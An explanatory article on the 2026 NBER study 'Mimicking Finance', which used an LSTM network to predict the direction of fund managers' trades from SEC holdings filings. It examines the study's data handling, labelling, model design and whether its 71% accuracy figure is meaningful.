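# The Harvard study that used AI to predict fund managers' trades

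## What the study asked and what it reported

Cohen, Lu and Nguyen reported in *Mimicking Finance* (2026) that a fairly simple neural network can predict most of the trades that managers of US stock funds make. The network predicted whether a manager would raise, keep or cut the number of shares the fund held in each stock, and on average it was right about 71% of a fund's trades in a quarter. A naive baseline that always predicted the most common action in the fund's training period was right 52% of the time. The managers whose trades the network predicted least accurately went on to earn better returns than their peers, while those it predicted most accurately earned worse returns. The gap between the two groups reached 0.79 percentage points after four quarters.

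Lauren Cohen, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote the study with Yiwen Lu of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and Quoc H. Nguyen of DePaul University. Their data cover 1,706 funds from 1990 to 2023. The AI they used is an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, a 1997 design for sequential data, not a chatbot or a stock picker. It is trained on a fund's past trades and the conditions in which the manager made them, and it predicts what the manager is likely to do next.

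### What an active manager sells

A mutual fund pools money from many investors and buys securities with it. In an active fund, the manager decides which securities to buy, how many, and when to sell them, hoping to beat a benchmark, the market index against which investors judge the fund. For a fund that buys shares in large US companies, the benchmark is often the S&P 500. Some of the manager's decisions have little to do with opinions about companies. When investors add money, the manager has to put it somewhere, and when they withdraw it, the manager may have to sell something. The average fund in the study held about $700 million and had between three and four managers.

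An index fund holds the securities in a market index at low cost, and nobody has to judge which companies are good investments. Evidence Investor, a website critical of active fees, puts yearly charges at 0.75% to 1.0% for active funds and 0.07% to 0.20% for index funds, apparently for the British market. By those figures, an active fund costs 0.55 to 0.93 percentage points (55 to 93 basis points) more a year, and it has to earn that much extra before the investor is any better off. Many investors have decided that the odds are poor. For years they have moved money out of stock-picking funds and into index products, according to a Bloomberg report that Advisor Perspectives republished.

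The extra return that active managers promise goes by the name of alpha. People in the industry often use the word for any return above the benchmark. Researchers mean something stricter: the return beyond what a fund's exposure to known risk factors explains. With the market as the only factor, the calculation is

fund return − cash return = alpha + beta × (market return − cash return) + error,

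where beta measures how strongly the fund moves with the market. Suppose the market beats cash by 10 percentage points in a year, and a fund with a beta of 1.2 beats cash by 11. The fund has beaten the market. But its exposure alone would have produced 12 points, so (leaving the error term aside) its alpha is minus 1. An investor could have had a better result by borrowing a little and buying an index fund. Researchers usually add more factors to the equation, such as the difference in return between small and large companies, so that a manager gets no credit for merely holding a type of stock that did well.

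Cohen and colleagues also compare funds with their peers, using categories from Morningstar, a company that collects data on funds and groups them by the kind of stock they hold. Nine of these categories combine company size (small, mid-sized or large) with a style (value, growth or blend). Value funds hold shares that look cheap relative to the company's accounts, growth funds hold companies whose business investors expect to expand quickly, and blend funds hold a mixture of the two. A fund's peer-adjusted return is its own return minus the average return of the funds in its category. If a mid-cap value fund returns 8% in a year when the average mid-cap value fund returns 7.5%, its peer-adjusted return is 50 basis points. A fund can beat its peers and still trail a cheap index fund, as this one would if an index of mid-cap value stocks returned 9% that year.

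### How outsiders can see the trades

Fund managers do not publish their trades, but US mutual funds must file lists of their holdings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Cohen and colleagues used Morningstar's database of these filings to get the number of shares each fund held in each company. Some funds filed quarterly and others only twice a year.

A manager's trades can be worked out from two consecutive lists of a fund's holdings. If the fund held 100,000 shares of a company at the end of March and 120,000 at the end of June, the manager bought a net 20,000 shares, and the trade direction for that quarter is up. The comparison uses share counts because a rising share price increases a position's dollar value even if the manager does nothing.

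If a manager bought 50,000 shares in April and sold them again in May, neither trade would appear in the two lists, which also do not show the day, the price or the reason for any trade. The fund company itself has much of this information. Jonathan Reuter of Boston College, who commented on the paper in *Discussion of Mimicking Finance* (2025), pointed out that employers hold private data on why their managers trade and how the trades turn out. Reuter thinks the new tools will probably help these employers less than they help academics and rival firms, who can use them to catch up with what the fund company already knows.

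### Should anyone pay for a predictable trade?

The paper starts from the principle that employers and clients should stop paying a premium for any part of a worker's behaviour or skill that someone can reproduce at low cost. Cohen and colleagues apply this to US asset management, a market they put at $54 trillion, and ask how much of a manager's trading an outsider could reproduce from the manager's past.

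Cohen and colleagues borrow their frame from labour economics. In 2003 David Autor and colleagues argued that computers replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in non-routine ones, such as analysis. Cohen and colleagues apply this distinction to fund management, classing the trades their model can predict as routine and the rest as non-routine. A better model would therefore turn some non-routine trades into routine ones, even if the manager had changed nothing.

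The authors then argue that an investor who observes only how much a manager trades cannot tell judgment from habit, because a manager with little skill can trade as much as a gifted one. Once a model predicts the habitual trades, the investor can subtract them and pay for the rest. This argument is theoretical, and the study tests only part of it, because Cohen and colleagues measured trading and returns but did not have data on managers' salaries.

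Reuter supplied the closest available figures, from research with three co-authors that took managers' incomes from mortgage applications. The 650 people who managed only active funds had a median income of $380,000, against $222,000 for the 45 who managed only passive funds. The means differ much more, at $751,000 and $272,000, because some active managers earn a great deal. Reuter expected passive managers to be the most predictable and the easiest to replace with an algorithm, so the pattern fits the study's principle. But the figures compare two kinds of job, with few people in one of them. They don't show whether less predictable active managers earn more than predictable ones, and Reuter called finding that out the crucial next step.

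At a public lecture in Singapore, whose question session Nanyang Business School published as *Mimicking Finance* (2026), the moderator asked whether managers should be penalized for being predictable. Cohen answered that the issue was pricing rather than punishment, and that work others can mimic cheaply should earn what cheap work earns. In the Bloomberg report that Advisor Perspectives carried, Cohen granted that predictable trades can be necessary, for instance to keep cash available, adjust risk or rebalance a portfolio. But if an algorithm can anticipate 71% of a manager's decisions, Cohen said, "it becomes very hard to justify active-management fees for that portion".

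This argument leaves a gap between predicting a decision and being able to make it. Reuter joked about being able to predict Cohen's presentation style and ability to publish well without being able to replicate either. The network predicts that a manager will buy more of a stock, but not how much or on which day, and anyone replacing the manager would need to know both. Reuter therefore called predicting the direction of a trade a necessary but not entirely satisfying first step.

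### Studying trades where others studied returns

Economists have argued about fund managers for more than half a century, mostly about their returns. Michael Jensen in 1968, Burton Malkiel in 1995 and Mark Carhart in 1997 all found that active managers fail to beat passive benchmarks after accounting for risk and costs. Other researchers, including Mark Grinblatt and Sheridan Titman from 1989 on, examined funds' holdings and found that the stocks managers selected earned abnormal returns. Both groups wanted to know whether managers can pick stocks, and researchers first used machine learning to study the same question. *Machine-Learning the Skill of Mutual Fund Managers* (Kaniel, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is part of a line of work that predicts a fund's performance from the characteristics of the fund and its stocks.

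Cohen and colleagues first predict a manager's trades and only then examine performance. One practical advantage is that trades provide more data than returns. A fund with 75 stocks produces four quarterly returns a year, each heavily influenced by luck, but about 300 trade directions. The whole sample holds 5,434,702 observations of one stock in one fund in one quarter, or roughly 3,200 per fund. These observations are not independent, since a manager facing a wave of withdrawals may cut dozens of positions at once, but they still give a model far more to learn from than quarterly returns do. Trades are also easier to predict than share prices, because they reflect the decisions of a few professionals with settled habits rather than those of millions of people with changing expectations.

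Cohen and colleagues describe themselves as the first to explore which parts of a financial decision-maker's behaviour technology can learn and repeat. The claim is fair if read narrowly. Their literature survey includes a 2024 paper by Xavier Gabaix and colleagues, who trained sequence models on institutions' holdings to predict where an asset would rank in an investor's portfolio. Cohen and colleagues add to this by predicting the direction of trades and linking those predictions to pay and later returns.

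### Publication history

The study circulated for some months before the press noticed it. On 12 September 2025, Cohen gave the keynote address at the University of Southern California's *Conference on Emerging Technologies in Accounting and Financial Economies*, whose participants the authors thank. The programme gives no title for the talk, so it is unclear whether it was about this paper. The first public discussion with a firm date was on 5 December 2025, when Reuter commented on a draft at a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organisation. Reuter called the paper provocative and early-stage. The slides from that discussion already show the 71%, the 1,706 funds and the 5,434,702 observations, so these figures did not change between the draft and the published version.

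Cohen's Singapore lecture followed on 15 January 2026. The NBER issued the study in February as working paper 34849. Economists use working papers to circulate results for comment before a journal publishes them. Bloomberg reported on 24 February that the paper had been posted the week before, meaning the week of 16 February.

Many readers learned of the study from a Reuters column of 4 March by Joachim Klement, an investment strategist at the bank Panmure Liberum. In *Investors can still outwit AI, but only if they're unpredictable*, Klement (2026) gave neither the paper's title nor its date, and newspapers reprinted the column in the following days. This may be why people often date the study to March 2026. The paper by Cohen and colleagues is from February 2026, the date given on its title page and in the catalogue EconPapers.

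Lu was due to present the paper again, under the same title, at the University of Connecticut's *11th Annual Finance Conference* (2026) on 12 May 2026. That month, the economics database IDEAS listed only one version of Cohen and colleagues' study, the NBER working paper, so the February figures are the ones to use.

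## Building the predictor from fund filings

Anyone who repeats the study will spend more effort on the data than on the AI. Before training the network, Cohen and colleagues had to convert 34 years of irregular filings into regular quarterly data, label each position in each quarter as a buy, a hold or a sale, and attach a description of its circumstances. The network is conventional. They made most of the choices that could distort the 71% result while preparing the data, and they discuss several of those choices only briefly.

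### The funds and positions in the sample

Cohen and colleagues wanted a sample of active US stock funds, so they dropped index funds, international funds, balanced funds (which also hold bonds) and funds that invest in a single sector. Some of these may remain in the sample, because a later chart has an "other" group that they describe as including sector and geographic funds. A fund also had to span at least seven calendar years and hold at least ten securities in a quarter. That left 1,706 funds, and the study covers the 100 largest positions in each.

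The holdings come from Morningstar, while data on fund size, returns, fees and investor flows come mainly from CRSP, an academic database of US securities and funds. Cohen and colleagues matched the two datasets by ticker symbol and, where that failed, by CUSIP, a code that identifies US securities.

The sample includes funds that no longer exist, which guards against survivorship bias, the error of studying only funds that lasted. The seven-year minimum still leaves some of that bias, since a fund that closed after five years never enters the sample. The method needs seven years of data because each window of training and testing is 28 quarters long. The managers' average tenure is over 13 years, and the shortest in the summary table is 28 quarters. The 71% figure therefore describes established funds with long-serving managers, and it might be quite different for a new manager at a new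 fund.

The paper reports a total of 5,434,702 observations, but one of its regressions uses 5,958,755 at the same level of detail, about 524,000 more. The paper does not explain the difference.

### Gaps between filings

Until 2004, US funds had to disclose their complete holdings only twice a year. The SEC's *Shareholder Reports and Quarterly Portfolio Disclosure of Registered Management Investment Companies* (2004) raised that to once every fiscal quarter. Funds later had to report monthly data on Form N-PORT, which replaced an earlier form, but the public still gets one list a quarter. The SEC decided in 2024 to publish all twelve months, then postponed the change to November 2027. The SEC's *Form N–PORT Reporting* (2026) proposes dropping monthly publication before it begins.

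| Rule | Complete holdings available to the public | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2004 rule | Twice a year | About 70 days after the half-year ends |
| 2004 rule | Every fiscal quarter | 60 days after the first and third quarters, about 70 after the others |
| Form N-PORT, as in force in February 2026 | Last month of every fiscal quarter | 60 days after the quarter ends |
| 2024 amendment, postponed to November 2027 | Every month | 60 days after the month ends |

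To get a figure for every quarter regardless of what a fund had filed, Cohen and colleagues put the fund's position in each stock on a monthly calendar, filled missing months with the last known value, and kept only March, June, September and December. This doesn't distort the data for a fund that files at the end of each calendar quarter.

If a fund files only in June and December, copying its June holdings into September creates holds that never happened. Suppose the fund owns 10,000 shares of a company in June, buys 300 in August and another 300 in November. The data show 10,000 shares in June, 10,000 in September and 10,600 in December. The manager bought in both quarters, but the labels are a hold and then a buy. This happens to every stock in the fund, so each third quarter appears to have no trading and each fourth quarter includes six months of it.

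This pattern is easy to predict. A network that had learned the fund's filing schedule could predict a hold for every position in the quarters without a filing and be right every time. If it were right about half the positions in the other quarters, its accuracy for the fund would be 75%. This is an inference from the method Cohen and colleagues describe. They do not report how many labels are copies, or what the accuracy would be on only the quarters with a new filing at both ends.

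Cohen and colleagues plot accuracy from early 1995 to early 2023, and about a third of those quarters fall before the 2004 rule, when the problem should be worst. Some funds disclosed more than they had to. The SEC cites an estimate that about 56% of US stock funds' portfolio disclosures at the end of 2019 were voluntary monthly ones. These would fill many gaps, but Cohen and colleagues name only SEC filings and prospectuses as the source of Morningstar's holdings data.

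There is some evidence against a large effect. If artificial holds accounted for much of the 71%, accuracy should have dropped once quarterly filing became compulsory. Cohen and colleagues found it fairly stable throughout, with a slight rise towards the end. But something else may have raised accuracy at the same time, and they suggest the spread of quantitative investing. Rerunning the model on fresh filings alone would settle the question.

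The rules use fiscal quarters, so the data can assign trades to the wrong calendar quarter. A fund whose fiscal year ends in October files lists for January, April, July and October. When these lists are carried forward, January's is used for March and April's for June. The trades assigned to the second calendar quarter therefore took place from February through April.

When a manager sells a whole position, the stock disappears from the fund's next list of holdings, so the procedure has to distinguish a sale from a missing record. Cohen and colleagues say they carry holdings forward for each pair of fund and stock. Taken literally, this would keep a sold stock in the data at its old share count. Their code presumably handles this, but they don't explain how. They also fill gaps of up to six months when a stock disappears and then returns, so a manager who sold out in February and bought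 the same number of shares back in June would show no trade.

Some purchases appear late in the data because funds may list up to 5% of their portfolio's value as unnamed "miscellaneous securities", provided they have held these securities for no more than a year and have never disclosed them by name. Such a purchase appears only when the fund first names the stock. According to the SEC, funds use this exemption to stop others trading ahead of them.

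Managers can also buy recent winners or sell losers just before the fund lists its holdings, a practice called window dressing. Investors complained of it when they petitioned the SEC for more frequent disclosure. In a quarter-end list, these would look like ordinary trades.

### Turning share counts into labels

For each position, Cohen and colleagues compute the relative change in the number of shares from one quarter to the next:

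change = (shares next quarter − shares this quarter) / (shares this quarter + 1)

A change of +0.01 (1%) or more counts as a buy, a change of −0.01 or less as a sale, and anything in between as a hold. If a fund goes from 10,000 to 10,080 shares, the change is 80 / 10,001, or 0.8%, so it counts as a hold. An increase to 10,200 shares is 2.0%, so it counts as a buy.

The 1 in the denominator avoids a division by zero when the fund does not yet own the stock. It has little effect on large positions, though an increase from 10,000 to 10,100 shares comes to 0.99990% and is just too small to count as a buy. With the 1 added, a position with no shares in either quarter has a change of 0 / 1 = 0, so it counts as a hold even though the fund does not own the stock.

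The 1% band keeps trivial adjustments from counting as decisions, but it doesn't separate decisions from routine cash management. If investors add 2% to a fund and the manager spreads the money evenly over 75 stocks, all 75 count as buys. If they add 0.8%, all 75 count as holds. Quarterly flows in the study averaged $5.29 million, or 0.8% of the average fund's assets. But the standard deviation was $109 million, so many funds must cross the 1% threshold in one quarter and not in the next.

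Stock splits could also create false trades. In a two-for-one split, a company replaces each share with two worth half as much. A fund with 10,000 shares now has 20,000, and unless someone adjusts the earlier figure, the increase is labeled a buy. Cohen and colleagues do not say whether they made this adjustment. It is routine in this kind of research, so they may have made it without mentioning it.

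### Slots by rank

An LSTM needs the same number of inputs at every step, but funds hold different numbers of stocks. Cohen and colleagues therefore rank a fund's holdings by market value each quarter and place them in numbered slots, with the largest in slot 1. If there are 100 slots and the fund holds 75 stocks, slots 76 to 100 contain placeholder data flagged as padding.

Each slot represents a rank by position value, so the stock in it can change. Suppose a fund's largest position is 10,000 shares of company A at $50, worth $500,000, and its second largest is 9,000 shares of company B at $52, worth $468,000. Over the quarter, A's share price falls to $45 and B's stays the same. The position in A is now worth $450,000, so the two companies swap slots even though the manager hasn't traded either stock.

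If the program computed labels by slot, slot 1 would go from 10,000 shares to 9,000 and slot 2 from 9,000 to 10,000, producing labels for a sale and a purchase that never took place. It makes more sense to compute the labels stock by stock and then assign the slots. It is not entirely clear from the paper which method the program used. The formula has subscripts for the fund and the quarter but not for the stock, and the text refers to a "security position". Reuter ran the December draft through refine.ink, a paid AI reviewing tool, which flagged the description of how the data enter the LSTM as ambiguous and in need of clarification for anyone who wanted to reproduce the work.

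Even with correct labels, the sequence in a slot can jump from one company to another. The inputs reduce this problem because each position includes its share counts from up to six earlier quarters. If these counts follow the stock, the network still gets the stock's own trading history when the stock changes slots. The jumps would matter most in the lower half of a portfolio, where positions are often close in size and a small price change alters their order.

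In a summary table, the average position is worth about $5.8 million, but the median is 0.00, so at least half of the observations have a recorded value of zero. Cohen and colleagues don't explain why. Padding can't make up half of the data, because one of their regressions, which relates accuracy to company size, uses 5.3 million observations that must all have a real company attached. Perhaps many of the zeros are stocks that the fund had already sold or had not yet bought, kept in the grid with zero shares, in which case a large part of the data would consist of holds in stocks that the fund did not own. Or the database may lack the dollar value of many positions and record zero instead.

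### The inputs and the disclosure delay

Cohen and colleagues give the network five kinds of information.

| Group | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Fund | Past returns, net investor flows, size, and how far the fund leans towards value stocks or recent winners |
| Stock | Company size, accounting value relative to market value, past returns, exposure to common risk factors |
| Peers | How often funds in the same Morningstar category raised, cut or kept their positions |
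| Economy | Short- and long-term interest rates, the gaps between them, and the extra yield on riskier corporate bonds |
| Position | Market value, past share counts, changes in portfolio weight, rank, and the padding flag |

The inputs are all numbers. The list has no news articles, no transcripts of company calls and nothing the manager has written or said.

Cohen and colleagues write that they lag all inputs so that these are observable when the network makes its prediction. That is true for someone inside the fund company, but an outsider has to wait for the fund's filing to become public. If a fund's fiscal quarter ends on 31 March, its list of holdings may not be public until 30 May, two thirds of the way through the quarter that the network is supposed to predict. The SEC gives a similar example: a fund that buys a stock on 1 January may not have to reveal it until 30 May. The peer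 inputs are also delayed, because they depend on other funds' filings.

The paper does not discuss this delay. A member of the public could not have made the same forecasts at the start of each quarter, because only older holdings were available then. The delay does not undermine the paper's main question, which is whether past behaviour contains enough information to predict the next trade.

The SEC argued against publishing fund holdings monthly, warning that outsiders could use AI to predict a manager's unfinished or future trades and then copy the fund or trade ahead of it. More frequent lists of holdings would give such a model more training data and more recent inputs.

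For funds with unusual fiscal years, some inputs may instead be too recent. The fund that files in January and April made the relevant trades between February and April, but inputs dated the end of March include investor flows from February and March. The network would then be predicting trades partly from events that happened during the same period. This is also an inference, and it would not apply if Cohen and colleagues lagged the inputs by another quarter.

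### How the LSTM works

The small network in the study is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a 1997 design by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber that financial researchers have used for years. In *Deep learning with long short-term memory networks for financial market predictions*, Fischer and Krauss (2017) called LSTMs state of the art for learning from sequences but still uncommon for financial data. A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT uses a newer design, the transformer, and learns from vast amounts of text. The study's network learned from no text and can produce only the probabilities of a buy, a hold or a sale.

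An LSTM works through a sequence one step at a time, and here each step is a quarter. It carries two sets of numbers from step to step: a memory, C, and an output, h. Three gates control them. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 for every memory cell, and the network computes it from the current inputs x and the previous output. In the notation that Cohen and colleagues use, slightly simplified, one step looks like this:

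forget gate: f(t) = σ(W_fx · x(t) + W_fh · h(t−1) + b_f)

input gate: i(t) = σ(W_ix · x(t) + W_ih · h(t−1) + b_i)

candidate memory: C̃(t) = tanh(W_cx · x(t) + W_ch · h(t−1) + b_c)

new memory: C(t) = f(t) ⊙ C(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ C̃(t)

output gate: o(t) = σ(W_ox · x(t) + W_oh · h(t−1) + b_o)

new output: h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(C(t))

The network learns the weights W and b in training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it to the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication.

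For example, suppose a memory cell starts the quarter at 0.8, with a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.2 and a candidate value of −0.5. Its new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.62, so the cell keeps most of its old content and shifts a little towards the new evidence. With an output gate of 0.5, the cell passes on 0.5 × tanh(0.62), or about 0.28. If the forget gate stayed at 0.9 for eight quarters, 43% of the original value would survive, compared with less than 0.5% if the gate stayed at 0.5.

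The design solves a problem with earlier recurrent networks. During training, the error signal has to travel back through every step of the sequence, and in those networks it tended to fade to nothing or grow out of control. The addition in the memory equation gives the signal an easier path. That matters in sequences of hundreds of steps, but Cohen and colleagues use sequences of eight, and the inputs already include share counts from earlier quarters. Reuter had also asked ChatGPT to critique the draft, and it objected that LSTMs suit long sequences, whereas the fund data are sparse and padded, and suggested that the authors should try other models. Reuter thought the objection looked legitimate. A much simpler model with the same inputs might do about as well, but the paper compares the LSTM only with the naive baseline, so it doesn't settle the question.

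After the eighth quarter, another layer turns the output into three scores for each stock, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score, then divides each result by their sum. Scores of 0.92 for a sale, 0.41 for a hold and 0 for a buy become probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

### About a dozen training sequences

Cohen and colleagues train the network on 20 consecutive quarters of a fund's history and test it on the next eight. In one window, they train on 2000 to 2004 and test on 2005 and 2006. Each later window starts and ends one quarter after the previous one. They keep the quarters in order because a network trained on 2006 data and tested on 2005 would be using information from after the period it was predicting.

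The network trains on sequences of eight consecutive quarters within each 20-quarter training window. A window contains only 13 such sequences, and the label of the last one depends on holdings in quarter 21, which belongs to the test period. Keeping the training and test data strictly separate therefore leaves 12. Neighbouring sequences share seven of their eight quarters, and at most two sequences fit in a window without overlapping.

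The paper's description implies a separate network for each fund and window, since the size of the network depends on how many stocks the fund holds in that window. The regressions use 53,878 accuracy scores, each for one fund in one quarter. If every score comes from its own window, the researchers trained tens of thousands of small networks, each on about a dozen sequences. Each network therefore had only a small fraction of the 5.4 million observations to learn from.

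A rough calculation suggests that the network has far more weights than training labels. Suppose a fund holds 75 stocks with 30 inputs each, and the network has 75 memory cells. (The authors do not state the number of inputs, and say only that the number of cells grows with the number of stocks.) Each quarter then enters the network as a single list of 2,250 numbers, and the LSTM layer has 4 × 75 × (2,250 + 75 + 1) = 697,800 weights. If each sequence supplies one label per stock, 13 sequences supply 975 labels. Such a network can memorise its training data without learning anything that holds in later quarters.

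Part of the imbalance comes from joining all the stocks into one list. The network then has separate weights for each slot, so what it learns about the stock in slot 12 doesn't help it with the one in slot 13. Cohen and colleagues could have treated each stock as its own sequence and used the same weights for all of them, which would have given the 75-stock fund close to a thousand sequences. The advantage of their approach is that the network can use the whole portfolio at once. If a manager tends to trim the largest holding to pay for additions to smaller ones, a model of single stocks would struggle to detect that.

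The authors try to keep the network from memorising the training data. They use dropout, switching off a random quarter of the signals during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. They also limit training to 50 passes through the data and stop sooner if the error no longer improves on validation data, which are examples set aside to decide when to stop. The paper divides each window only into training and test quarters, so it is unclear where the validation data come from. Taking them from the training quarters would leave even fewer sequences to learn from. Taking them from the test quarters would be worse, because the authors would be choosing the stopping point that suits the quarters they later score.

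The scale of the inputs could also cause problems for anyone rebuilding the model. Cohen and colleagues write that they did not need to normalise the inputs because the slots arrange them by relative rank. But ranking changes the order of the numbers, not their size. A position's market value may be in the millions, while an interest rate may be 0.04. An input of 20 is enough to push σ to within a few billionths of 1, so raw dollar values could leave the gates stuck fully open or fully shut. The summary statistics also contain a six-month stock return of 889,900%, which looks like a data error. The code may rescale the inputs somewhere, and anyone copying the method should do so too.

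### Masks and the training loss

Cohen and colleagues add two masks, rules that override the network where the researchers consider its input or output meaningless. One mask skips any quarter in which every slot is padding, so the network does not learn from placeholder data.

A mask also adjusts the predicted probability of a sale, because a fund cannot sell a stock it does not own. Unless the fund has held the stock in all eight quarters of the sequence, the mask sets the probability of a sale to zero and rescales the probabilities of a hold and a buy to total 100%. For example, probabilities of 50% for a sale, 30% for a hold and 20% for a buy become 0%, 60% and 40%, which changes the prediction from a sale to a hold.

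The mask is stricter than it needs to be, because it rules out sales of stocks bought only a year ago. The authors mention a looser version that requires only that the fund held the stock in the last quarter of the sequence, which fits the stated purpose better. If the program tracks slots instead of stocks, even the strict version might not confirm that the fund held the same stock throughout, because a slot can stay full for eight quarters while the stocks in it change.

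Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predicted probabilities were:

loss = −Σ w_c · y_c · log p_c

The sum runs over the three classes. The term y_c is 1 for what the manager did and 0 for the other two, so only the probability of the true class counts. If the network gave a sale a probability of 50% and a purchase 20%, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, when the manager sold and 1.61 when the manager bought. The weights w_c are all 1 by default, so a missed sale adds as much to the loss as a missed hold given the same probability. When one class is much more common than the others, the network can therefore reduce its loss substantially by giving that class a higher probability.

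Cohen and colleagues also describe an optional version that multiplies the loss by (1 − p), where p is the probability of the true class. In the example, the two losses become 0.35 and 1.29, so the loss for the poor prediction is now 3.7 times that for the better one, up from 2.3 times. This shifts the training towards positions that are hard to classify. They do not say which version produced the published results, but they say they scored only positions that the mask allows to be sold, so the 71% excludes recently bought stocks.

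## Judging whether 71% is a high score

Cohen and colleagues got the 71% by averaging more than 53,000 scores, each for one fund in one quarter. A fund with ten scored positions counts as much as a fund with a hundred, so the network's accuracy over all trades taken together may be somewhat different.

| Prediction accuracy | LSTM | Naive baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.73 | 0.53 |
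| Standard deviation | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Lowest | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Highest | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Managers below 0.50 | 11.11% | 44.38% |

The LSTM's scores are higher than the baseline's and closer together, though some are still very low. Its perfect scores are less remarkable if only a few positions were scored. With five positions and a 71% chance of being right on each, the LSTM would get all five right 18% of the time. With 50 positions, it would almost never get them all right unless the manager was trading most of them in the same direction.

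The baseline's score of zero suggests that managers do sometimes trade that way. In any quarter, the most common of the three actions must account for at least a third of a fund's positions, so a baseline score below a third means the manager's usual action was not the most common one that quarter. This could happen when a manager who usually holds receives a large sum from investors and adds to every position. Part of the network's advantage may come from recognising such quarters.

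Accuracy differs little between fund styles or over time, which Reuter found surprising. It was highest for mid-cap blend funds, at 75% on average, and the network beat the baseline in all nine of Morningstar's style categories. The network's accuracy rose slightly late in the sample but the baseline's did not, so the rise probably doesn't come from managers repeating their most common action more often.

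### The size of the gain

The network beats the baseline by 19 percentage points, which Cohen and colleagues also express as a 36.5% increase (0.71 / 0.52 = 1.365). The baseline gets about 48 positions in 100 wrong and the network about 29, so the network makes about 40% fewer errors (19 / 48).

Counting errors is more informative when the baseline is already good. An improvement from 80% to 99% is also 19 points, and a relative increase of only 24%, but it removes 95% of the errors. By this measure, the network's gain is substantial but leaves most of the baseline's errors.

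Whether an accuracy score is high also depends on the number of possible answers. Chicago Booth's *Can AI Map Wall Street's Genome* describes LOBERT, a model that researchers at Tampere University trained on the messages that traders' computers send to a stock exchange. LOBERT predicts the next message with nearly 28% accuracy. That is lower than 71%, but LOBERT chooses among 293 kinds of message, so random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time, compared with 33% when there are three possible answers.

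### Which positions count

The score covers only stocks that the fund held in all eight quarters of the input sequence. It therefore leaves out some of the decisions that probably need the most judgment, such as choosing a new company to invest in or selling a recent purchase that now looks like a mistake.

The excluded positions could make up much of a portfolio. The median fund in the study replaced 46% of its portfolio in a year. The first and last holdings lists in an eight-quarter sequence are seven quarters, or 1.75 years, apart. If the fund replaced its holdings evenly, only about 34% of the portfolio (0.54^1.75) would have been there throughout. The true share is probably higher, because turnover also includes partial sales and additions to existing positions, and because many managers keep a stable core of stocks and trade the rest more often. Cohen and colleagues do not report how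 many positions they scored.

The restriction stops stocks that the fund does not own from inflating the score, since the network could easily label them as holds.

The baseline may also be weaker than it needs to be, because its single prediction is based on all positions in the training period but scored only on long-held ones. If a fund buys so many new companies that buying is its most common action, the baseline predicts a buy for every position, even if the manager usually leaves long-held stocks alone. Basing the prediction only on long-held stocks would avoid this.

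### How much comes from predicting inaction

When one answer is much more common than the others, which researchers call class imbalance, a model can score well by giving that answer most of the time. This is a familiar problem with holdings data. Izadifar and Rahmati (2026) warn in *Institutional Equity Holdings Prediction Using Node Affinities of Dynamic Graphs* that many positions change so rarely that it is hard to tell meaningful changes from routine maintenance.

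Cohen and colleagues do not say how many of the positions they studied were buys, holds and sales, or how well the network predicted each type. Reuter asked ChatGPT for a critique, and its output included the same issue of how much the absence of trading contributed to the accuracy.

An invented example shows why the breakdown matters. Suppose managers hold 520 of 1,000 positions, add to 240 and sell some or all of the other 240. Two models make these predictions:

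| What the manager did | A: hold | A: buy | A: sale | B: hold | B: buy | B: sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold (520) | **500** | 10 | 10 | **370** | 75 | 75 |
| Buy (240) | 125 | **105** | 10 | 50 | **170** | 20 |
| Sale (240) | 125 | 10 | **105** | 50 | 20 | **170** |

The correct predictions, shown in bold, add up to 710 for each model, so both are 71% accurate. But Model A finds only 210 of the 480 trades, or 44%, while Model B finds 340, or 71%. Model B also raises more false alarms. It is right about 69% of the trades it predicts, compared with 91% for Model A.

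Which model is better depends on how it will be used. A trader who acts only on the clearest signals might prefer Model A. Model B would be much better evidence that software can reproduce a manager's active decisions, because most of Model A's correct answers are predictions that nothing will happen.

The published figures put a rough lower limit on the share of trades the network predicted correctly. If 52% of positions were holds and the network got all of them right, it would still have to get at least 19 of the other 48 in every 100 right to reach 71%, or about 40% of the trades. Holds could be more common than that, because the baseline sometimes predicts the wrong action for the test period, and the limit would then be lower. If 65% of positions were holds, the network could reach 71% while predicting only 17% of the trades correctly.

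It would also help to know how accurate the network is when it assigns a high probability to its answer. LOBERT's developers tested this on a similar three-way question, whether a share price would rise, fall or stay the same. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's predictions that are right with the share of actual cases it finds. According to Chicago Booth, the F1 score rose from 0.51–0.55 to 0.82–0.88 when they counted only predictions with a confidence above 0.9. The fund-trading network also produces probabilities, so the researchers could run the same test.

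### Precision and accuracy

Cohen and colleagues call their score "prediction precision" but often describe it as accuracy. In machine learning these are different measures. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. Precision is calculated separately for each class: for buys, it is the share of predicted buys that really were buys. One common way to combine the classes is to weight each by how often it occurs:

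class-weighted precision = Σ (share of class c) × (correct predictions of c / all predictions of c)

The choice matters most for the baseline. Suppose a rule always predicts a hold, and holds make up a share p of the positions. The rule's accuracy is p. Its precision for holds is also p, and its precision for buys and sales counts as zero because it never predicts them. The class-weighted precision is therefore p × p, or p². A baseline score of 0.52 could mean an accuracy of 52%, or it could be a class-weighted precision that corresponds to an accuracy of about 72%, since 0.72² is about 0.52. (Because 0.52 is an average over many funds, 72% is the upper limit on the second reading.)

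The invented models show how far the two measures can diverge:

| | Accuracy | Class-weighted precision |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict a hold | 52% | 27% |
| Model A | 71% | 75% |
| Model B | 71% | 72% |

The constant rule scores much lower on class-weighted precision than on accuracy, and can even score below random guessing. If 72% of positions are holds, 14% buys and 14% sales, guessing at random in those proportions gives a class-weighted precision of 56%, against 52% for always predicting a hold, even though the random guesses are right only 56% of the time and the constant rule is right 72% of the time. If Cohen and colleagues used class-weighted precision, their network's advantage over the baseline could be partly or entirely due to the measure.

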